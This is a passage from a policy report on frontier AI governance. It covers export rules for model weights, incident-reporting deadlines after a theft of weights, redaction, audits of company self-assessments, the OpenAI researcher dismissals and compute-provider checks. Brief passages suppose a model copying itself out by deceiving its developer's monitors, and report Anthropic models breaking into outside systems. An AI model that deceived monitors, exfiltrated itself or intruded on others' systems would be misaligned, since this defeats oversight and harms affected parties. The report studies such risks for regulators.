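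Ownership records are the most reusable evidence, but each regime applies a different test to them. US sanctions rules block a company if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it. BIS adopted a similar rule for its Entity List in September 2025, then suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice extending the suspension. A wholly owned subsidiary of a company on the Entity List can therefore pass a name search of the list. The remote access rule depends on headquarters and ultimate parents, which may give another answer.

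A compute provider should trace the chain of owners once and then apply every ownership test to it. A developer can start from the ownership statement New York will require from 2027. According to the New York State Senate's text, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. This list helps with foreign-investment review, though a 3% investor with a board seat could matter more than a passive investor with 6%.

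### The export status of model weights

From January 2025 until November 2026, US export rules contained a control on model weights that BIS never enforced. The control, listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, anyone exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have needed a licence, whatever the destination. BIS would normally have approved exports to certain allies and refused the rest.

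The control had large exceptions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control did not cover open-weight models, or closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. A closed model built on an open-weight model was covered only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in total, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25.

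Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the same rule that restricted remote access. Holland & Knight notes that BIS also removed a companion provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

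Weights now have no classification of their own, but the EAR still covers some transfers of them. Cremean (2026) groups end-use and end-user controls, the Entity List, and deemed exports as "catch-all" rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the catch-all controls in Part 744 apply to any item if the exporter knows it may be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

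| What the developer does | Likely position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Outside the EAR, which generally excludes published software and technology |
| Lets a foreign customer send prompts to a US server | No export of the weights, if the customer can't download them |
| Copies closed weights to a server in London | An export, but usually one that needs no licence |
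| Gives a foreign engineer in California access to the weights | Possibly a deemed export, but usually one that needs no licence |
| Sends closed weights to a company on the Entity List | A licence is normally necessary |
| Sends closed weights to anyone, knowing that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use them | A licence is necessary |
| Does any of these after BIS sends a letter forbidding it | A licence is necessary for whatever the letter covers |

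The second row is based on BIS's past advice. According to the law firm Wiley, BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, but has not treated remote use as one if the user receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. This advice gives little assurance, because the Fable 5 directive cut off foreign users who had never received the weights.

BIS's May 2025 policy on "support" by Americans applies to a developer's staff. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the policy covers support through employment, so a US engineer who knowingly helps a Chinese company train a model for military intelligence may need a licence even if no chip or file crosses a border.

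The withdrawal also affects foreign-investment review. The parties to some investments in companies that make "critical technologies" must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), and that category depends largely on export classifications. Without 4E091, holding frontier weights doesn't by itself put a developer in the category, though something else the company makes may. CFIUS can still review many deals that don't require notice.

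Under export rules, a developer may publish a dangerous model to the whole world without a licence, but needs one to send a harmless model to a single company on a restricted-party list. An assessor therefore shouldn't count "no licence required" in an export file as evidence that a transfer is safe, because it describes only the transfer's legal status.

### Who must hear about stolen weights

Suppose a large, publicly traded US developer has signed the EU Code. It trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations and runs it on rented servers in Finland, where the cloud company has its main EU office. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the cloud company discovers that an intruder has copied two terabytes of files. At noon, the developer confirms that the files were the model's weights. Nobody has yet been hurt, and no government contract covers the servers.

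| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Cloud company to the Finnish authorities | Early warning by 9 a.m. on 2 March; fuller notice by 9 a.m. on 4 March; final report within a month of that notice | Yes |
| EU Code | Developer to the AI Office | 6 March, five days after it learned of the theft | Yes |
| US securities law | Developer to investors, in a public filing | 9 March, if it decides on 3 March that the theft is material | Yes, if material |
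| CIRCIA | Each covered company to CISA | 72 hours, so 4 March | Only if the final rule is in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the new state office | 72 hours, so 4 March | No, because nobody has been hurt |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, so 16 March | No, for the same reason |
| Export rules | Developer to BIS | None | No; disclosure is voluntary |

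Under the two state laws, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group used the stolen model to attack a hospital in April and injured a patient, the developer would then have to report the theft. If it learned of the injury on 22 April, it would have to notify New York by 25 April and California by 7 May, up to 67 days after the theft. The developer might also argue that the attackers had used a different model, which would be hard to disprove.

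Both laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a theft that has injured nobody, however dangerous the thief, because such a theft isn't yet a critical safety incident.

If the model had copied itself out by deceiving the developer's monitors, the developer might have to report the incident even if no one was injured. Both laws cover deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Neither law requires developers to report incidents involving a model below the compute threshold, even after a death, though California encourages them to do so.

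Under the New York text, a developer that fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $1 million cap that law firms quote applies only to the first violation.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) should eventually fill part of the gap. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) explains that companies will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* notes that these duties apply to covered companies in 16 sectors. Information technology is one of those sectors, so a large cloud company would probably have to report this theft, and the developer might have to as well.

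But the duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA has repeatedly missed its target dates. After the agency held public meetings in June, Fein, Skeath and Leslie wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) that the rule might finally be taking shape. It was still unfinished on 21 September 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, companies can plan for the 72-hour deadline but aren't required to report under it.

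Securities law doesn't fill the gap, because it is designed to protect investors. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The theft of an old model might not be material if free models already match it. The US attorney general can also delay a disclosure, initially for 30 days, if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

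A privately held developer would have no such filing to make. It would have to tell European authorities about the theft within a day, but might not have to tell any American authority. It would probably call the FBI anyway, but its incident plan shouldn't leave that decision to whoever is on duty. A sensible plan would make any confirmed copying of weights the single internal trigger for reporting, and list the authorities to call whether or not a statute requires it.

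Government contracts can shorten the deadlines. If the weights had been on a FedRAMP-approved service, the provider would have had to alert federal customers and CISA within an hour. A defence contractor must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about an incident that affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it.

Most of the developer's deadlines run from when it learns of the theft, and it may depend on the cloud company to tell it. If the cloud company took ten days to pass on the news, the EU Code's five-day period would start on 11 March. The contract between them should therefore require the cloud company to call the developer within hours, before either company knows whether the incident meets a legal threshold.

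### Publishing findings without helping attackers

An assessment that explains exactly how a model helped testers make a weapon would be useful to terrorists as well as regulators. California and New York let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. According to AGORA's copy of the California law, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

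A good redaction leaves the conclusion readable. The developer could publish that its model crossed the threshold for biological weapons and that novices with the model scored 30 points higher on a written plan than novices without it. It could also state that it had removed the name of the pathogen and the steps where the model helped. If it removed the score as well, readers couldn't tell whether the model had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

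Neither law requires an official to approve redactions beforehand, and "trade secrets" could cover almost anything a developer wants to hide. The five-year rule gives investigators something to check later, but they would need a reason to look.

Incident reports get more protection. Both states exempt them from public records requests. In California, the public will see only an annual summary, first due in 2027, that combines the incidents and removes the names. New York's first summary is due in 2028. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the legislators and governor who receive California's reports may get redacted versions. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials will have to keep the summaries vague or risk revealing which company had the incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

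### Sharing findings with another government

A developer can usually let British testers use a model on American servers without exporting the weights. Sending them a copy of the weights is an export, but it normally needs no licence since the withdrawal of 4E091. An order like the June directive would restrict both, because that directive covered all foreign nationals, with no announced exception for an ally's testers.

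Test results can be harder to share than the model. If a model produces detailed instructions for making a controlled chemical or a missile part, export rules may cover those instructions as technology, even though no person wrote them. Nuclear weapons information falls under stricter laws. Results from a classified US test can't go to a foreign government without official permission.

This could put a developer in conflict with the EU AI Office, which expects a full report on each model. The Code lets signatories leave out what national security laws forbid them to share. But an ordinary confidentiality agreement with a US agency isn't a law, so a developer that signed an overly broad one might be unable to comply with both the agreement and the Code. Before signing, a developer should ask for an exception for reports that other governments require.

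The reverse problem can also arise. Suppose AISI tells a developer in confidence about a flaw in its model. The American redaction clauses mention US national security and federal and state law, but not a foreign government's secrets. The developer could probably withhold the details on grounds of public safety or its own cybersecurity. If neither ground applied, British confidentiality alone would not be a listed reason for withholding them.

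Developers can avoid many of these disputes by putting the dangerous outputs in a separate annex, with its own list of permitted readers, as they write the record. They can then usually share the scores and the judgement about risk with several governments.

### Writing candidly when a court may read it

An honest assessment contains sentences that a plaintiff could use against the company in court, such as "we think there is a one in fifty chance that these safeguards fail". The company's lawyers may want to soften them, or to send the whole document through the legal department in the hope that a court will treat it as confidential legal advice.

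A developer has a weak case for withholding a risk assessment from a lawsuit on the ground that it was written for litigation. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer required by statute to assess its models would have an even weaker case.

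State law gives developers little legal protection. California and New York do not punish a developer's false statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence covers only the states' own penalties. An exemption from public records requests doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure. New York gives victims no new right to sue, but they keep the rights they already have.

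Federal law is more protective in places. CIRCIA bars the use of companies' mandatory reports as evidence in court, along with drafts they prepare solely for those reports, but the underlying facts remain open to discovery. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, the act expired on 1 October 2025 and Congress revived it in November only until 30 January 2026, so a company has to check that it is in force on the day it shares such information.

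Vague writing also carries legal risk. In 2024, the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator that it had described cyber risks to investors as hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken data. A developer could make the same mistake if it told investors in its annual report that a break-in "could" occur after its safety team had recorded one. In a lawsuit, the developer would probably have to hand over engineers' messages too, and a vague assessment would look worse beside them than a frank one.

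It is better to record the evidence, the estimates and the reasons for the decision plainly, and to keep legal advice in a separate memo. A frank document can help in court because it may show that the company took reasonable care, but it won't help a company that wrote down a serious danger and then ignored it.

### Can one assessment satisfy several governments?

The law already allows companies to reuse some compliance work. California and New York accept a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card, and require nearly identical contents, so one publication could serve both states. In the EU, a cloud company generally answers under NIS2 to the country of its main establishment rather than to regulators in all 27 member states.

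The equivalence clauses are narrow. Either state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its rules on reporting critical safety incidents, but only if the document is at least substantially equivalent to those rules and is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. In New York, a developer that uses this route must still send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

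CIRCIA would be an awkward substitute for California's reporting rule. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it deals with cyber incidents at infrastructure companies and wouldn't cover every way of losing control of a model. A law on frontier AI would fit better, if Congress passed one.

A developer should also check what it is committing to before it chooses a federal substitute. Once it declares that it will follow a designated document, failing to meet that document's standards violates state law. The clauses allow guidance as well as statutes to be designated, so a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable in California or New York against a developer that opted into it.

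Neither state's clause covers foreign law, so a report to the EU's AI Office doesn't fulfil a duty in California. New York's duties apply in addition to those under any other law.

One body of evidence can still support several reports, because the threat scenarios, test results, safeguards and estimates of remaining risk are the same for every government. Governments differ on which models and harms count and who may read the result, and a developer can handle those differences in an annex for each government. The EU annex would include the criteria for acceptable risk and cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The California annex would report on internal use every three months.

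The common part should state the facts, and the annexes should contain the commitments. If a large developer copied an EU commitment into its Californian framework, California could fine the developer for breaking it.

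## Whether a company's own assessment can be relied on

However many governments receive an assessment, they all read about tests that the company chose, in words that the company wrote. The case for relying on it anyway has three premises:

- The company knows its system better than anyone else does.
- It has good reason to find serious risks.
- Outsiders can check enough of its work to keep it honest.

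All three conditions have to hold, because a company can know its model thoroughly and withhold what it knows, or be honest and still be wrong.

### Does the company know its system best?

A company is usually better equipped than outsiders to assess its own models. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. She argues for independent testing, but this concentration of computing power and expertise also makes it hard to arrange.

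A developer can know more about its models than outsiders do and still not know enough to assess their risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Her objection applies less to hacking, where a model either gets into the target machine or doesn't.

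A review by METR (2026) shows that a developer can reach the right answer on poor evidence. In February, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model. It relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

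The developer also lacks information that only governments hold. It can run a trial to measure uplift, but it can't see who is planning an attack or what is holding them back. An intelligence agency might know that a particular group has a dangerous pathogen but can't work out how to spread it. Without that knowledge, the developer might test whether its model helps people grow the pathogen, which the group has already done, and report reassuring results.

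A developer can ask for help from government experts, who already test models under CAISI's agreements, sometimes in classified settings. But if the experts can't tell the developer's staff why a result worries them, the staff have to fix a danger they don't understand.

### Does it have reason to find serious risks?

A disaster would hurt the company that caused it, and companies do look for problems with their own models. Anthropic, for example, searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins by its models and published what it found, including cases that the victims had not noticed.

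A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $1 trillion, and that another month of testing would cost it $2 billion in profit and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. That month is worth $10 billion to the public but at most $1 billion to the shareholders. A board that considers only the shareholders will release the model without the extra testing, even if the assessment is accurate. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly change the calculation.

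Competition discourages companies from slowing down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate, published that November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its acceleration was consistent with Amodei's call, since he wanted the whole industry to slow down and a company that slows alone loses customers. But it shows that a company's own warning may do little to change what the company does.

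Defenders of self-assessment can point out that many people at these companies worry about the risks. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. Such people have a strong motive to find dangers, but they don't usually decide when a model goes on sale.

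### What can a framework's score reveal about conduct?

Outsiders usually start with what the company publishes. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

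Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

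The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having one was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on plans to look for previously unknown risks.

The scores measure written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a company may not keep. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. One of them led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark, so another team might have chosen different weights. Anthropic had the best score, but its models still broke into outside systems, and in one case it took about seven months for anyone at the company to notice. A company with a poor score might run careful internal audits that it leaves out of its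 framework.

A framework shows which conduct would count as a breach. If a developer writes that it "may consider" pausing development, it can continue in any circumstances without breaching its framework. In California, that wording also affects what the state can fine. Comparing versions of a framework shows how commitments have changed, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without a clear explanation. To learn what a company did, an outsider needs its test records, the dates of its decisions and the names of the people who made them.

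### Who chooses the auditor, and who edits the report?

Over about 11 weeks in 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

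Anthropic's August risk report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that rating, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also read a private version of the August report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

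*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement fairly reflected the central estimate, but most readers would have imagined a number further from 2.

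Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a second reader, such as a regulator, who could confirm that the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

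Control over publication has been contentious. Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders both said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't asking to approve the full text.

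Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise in public.

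SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It therefore has less freedom than the reviewer of the automated research chapter, even though its own chapter is the closest to national security. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

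The company also picks the evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in a company it assesses. The evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on developers for access and free use of their models.

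An evaluator that relies on a developer for access might soften its criticism to avoid losing that access. METR apparently didn't, since it criticised Anthropic's February report in May and received much deeper access later in the year. This is encouraging about METR, but it is little evidence of how a commercial firm would behave when one developer is a major client.

The White House accord doesn't solve this, because it doesn't specify who picks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safeguards and then approve them. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these provisions.

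### How much assurance could an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far readers should trust an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and decisions about safety.

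They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so even a good audit today can't do so.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a new release. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as a US board does for the firms that audit listed companies.

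The proposal draws on experience in other industries and doesn't test the method on AI developers. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea. The comparison with accounting is also limited, because accountants have detailed rules for calculating a profit and evaluators have none for estimating the chance that a model escapes control. Auditors can already check simpler facts, such as whether a promised test took place or who can copy the weights, and regulators could require those audits first.

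### Trust but verify in California

SB 53 is the main attempt to combine self-assessment with outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, and government bodies verify what they say. The report presents this as a way for lawmakers to avoid two risks: entrenching bad rules by acting early and leaving the public exposed by waiting.

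The report is a guide for officials and does not measure whether the law works. It identifies decisions that California still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It calls the law a critical first step and says the state will need stronger evaluators and enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator, so it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a warning from the expert report that inspired the law: "transparency alone is insufficient." The expert report cited the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence.

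The Carnegie report also discloses that one contributor now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers at OpenAI. This doesn't discredit their work, but it shows how few people have the necessary expertise and how often they move between writing the rules, applying them and working for the companies.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

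OpenAI began a leak inquiry after a news site reported that its Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the break-in. They asked to see the researchers' private messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the researchers had set the messages to disappear.

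OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), research leaders refer to a breach beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and insist the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

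The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never got a written explanation. The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. Greenblatt also denies being the source of the leak.

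Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Under either account, though, the case exposes a weakness in outside evaluation. METR needed someone inside OpenAI to explain the records and suggest where to look, and that person, unlike METR, could be fired for publishing criticism. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for helping an evaluator, and if OpenAI is right, a trusted employee didn't follow its rules for dealing with one, perhaps because the rules weren't clear enough.

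Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is one dismissed employee's account, and no survey supports it. However, OpenAI continued working with evaluators, and later in October it announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere. Written rules would be better evidence that it agrees. They should let evaluators interview staff in private, as METR has proposed, and require the company to give written reasons to any contact it dismisses.

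### Which remedy repairs which premise?

Each of the five main proposals addresses a different weakness.

| Remedy | Premise it mainly repairs | What it adds | What it leaves weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The company's knowledge | Secret information about attackers | Results mostly stay secret, and US testing is voluntary |
| Accredited auditors | Outside checks | Minimum skills, rules on conflicts, and an accreditation to lose | Some risks have no agreed test |
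| Resident examiners | Outside checks | Regular access to records and staff | The company may choose them and limit what they publish |
| Whistleblower protection | The company's motives | A greater chance that concealment fails | Someone has to risk a career first |
| Security clearances for company staff | The company's knowledge | Threat intelligence that developers can use to design tests | Cleared staff can't explain their reasons in public |

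Government testers need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the classified cyber standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money.

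California has started to set up accreditation for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, though Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year. The laws don't require developers to be audited. On 18 November, experts advising Newsom recommended compulsory independent testing and state-set safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

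The number of resident examiners matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and contrasts them with the teams that examine large banks. More importantly, bank examiners work for the government, so the bank can't replace them. A regulator could assign examiners to AI developers and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, which would remove the company's choice of auditor. The licensed verifiers in the federal bills would only limit that choice if developers could still pick among them.

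Whistleblower law might not have helped Korbak. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets them sue. But the law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, and doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add accredited evaluators and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

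Security clearances would let officials explain a worrying test result to a developer's staff. A handful of cleared staff could choose better test scenarios without telling colleagues why. But the government could withdraw a clearance during a dispute, and many researchers at American developers are foreign nationals who would struggle to get one.

None of the five alters the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a well-informed and thoroughly audited board would still save $2 billion by releasing the model. Only a rule that can stop a release, or liability large enough to outweigh that saving, would change the decision to release.

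### Who checks a compute provider's checks?

A compute provider has a more direct conflict of interest, because it investigates the customers who pay it. Refusing a suspicious client who wants 800 H100s would cost the provider about $17.5 million a year at the price assumed earlier. The chip seller that asks about the provider's customers also wants to make a sale, although BIS's presumption of knowledge gives the seller a reason to be careful.

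Audits of AI developers don't cover compute providers' assessments of other companies. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers' systems and practices, and California's register covers audits of AI systems. A provider's evidence consists of other companies' ownership records and bills, which it can't simply publish. Banking is a closer model because US banks must arrange independent tests of their checks against money laundering, and government examiners review the results.

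The auditor could start by repeating the provider's checks on a selection of customers. If 5% of the customer files contain serious errors, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one faulty file. But if the provider has 400 customers and one is a shell company for a weapons laboratory, the same sample has a 15% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore recheck every customer with a large amount of computing power and sample the rest.

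Repeating the company's assessment won't help if the auditor relies on the same forged documents. A regulator could authorise testers to pose as customers, some with a hidden parent company in Shenzhen and others with no such link but a short trading history. The regulator could then measure how many disguised customers the provider accepts and how many innocent ones it turns away. The testers would need legal protection because they would be signing up under false identities.

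A dishonest provider might leave a customer out of its files, so the auditor should also check how all the chips' time was used. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the provider bills customers for 5.9 million and records another million as idle or under repair, 300,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is equivalent to about 417 chips running all month, more than half the number of H100s needed to reach the BIS threshold. The provider could hide the gap by recording busy chips as idle, but the electricity company's meter readings might expose that.

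These methods could show that a provider knows its customers and has declared its capacity, but not what an honest-looking customer was training or whether it had rented more chips elsewhere. Finding those other rentals would take the combined reports that Heim and colleagues proposed, and the law would need to limit who could search those reports and why.
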